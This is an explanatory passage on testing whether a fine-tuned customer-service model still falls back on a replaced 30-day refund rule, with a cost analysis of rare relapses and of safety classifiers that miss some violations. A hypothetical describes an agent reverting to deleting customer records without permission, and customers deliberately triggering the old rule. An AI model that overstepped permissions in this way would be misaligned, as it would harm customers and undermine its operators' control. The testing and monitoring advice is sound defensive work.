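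The shop should give the same prompts to a control model that was never taught the old policy and use how often it answers "30 days" as the baseline. If training a control is too expensive, the shop can make a weaker comparison with an earlier checkpoint or a similar model that has the new policy in its prompt.

If the model still gives many old answers in one context, the shop can add new examples for that context and test again with fresh prompts. It should keep some other contexts out of training. If the old answers disappear only where it added examples, the rule is probably still there. The shop then has to decide whether to keep adding examples one context at a time or try to remove the rule.

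The whole set needs to run again after every later round of fine-tuning, even if the new data has nothing to do with refunds. Later training can weaken the new rule, as with the pronoun rule that a model learned and then lost, or bring back old material, as with the goblins. Searching the new training data for "30 days" before each round is an easy way to catch the second problem.

### When rare returns are tolerable

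Some replaced rules don't warrant this much effort. When little is at stake, a rare answer that still follows the old rule may be no worse than a model's ordinary mistakes. OpenAI, for example, says that a single goblin in an answer could be harmless, even charming.

The cost depends on the number of requests as well as on the rule. Suppose an old refund answer costs the shop 50 cents on average, since most customers return goods within 14 days. If a shop with a million requests a day gives 4,000 old answers, it loses $2,000 a day, which would soon exceed the cost of better tests. At the same rate, a shop with 1,000 requests a day would lose about $2 a day and could reasonably leave the problem alone.

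However, an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of customers. If the untested contexts are all in one language, a fifth of the customers who use that language get the wrong answer. Customers can also trigger the old rule deliberately. Once one of them finds that asking for a formatted returns page produces a 30-day promise, others can copy the request, and those contexts will make up more than 2% of the total.

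For other rules, even a very low rate is too high. If an agent used to be allowed to delete customer records without asking, and the old rule returns as often as in the refund example, the agent could delete records without permission 4,000 times a day. Customers can complain about a wrong refund period, but a deleted record may be impossible to recover.

A developer can accept more old answers from the model if another part of the system catches them. Ordinary software can compare a quoted refund period with the order date before the customer sees it, and this check works whether or not the model retains the old rule. Rules that require judgement need a classifier, which will miss some cases. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, which deliberately used borderline responses, BabelGuard-7B caught 49% of those that broke a rule. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 4,000 old answers would still reach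 customers each day.
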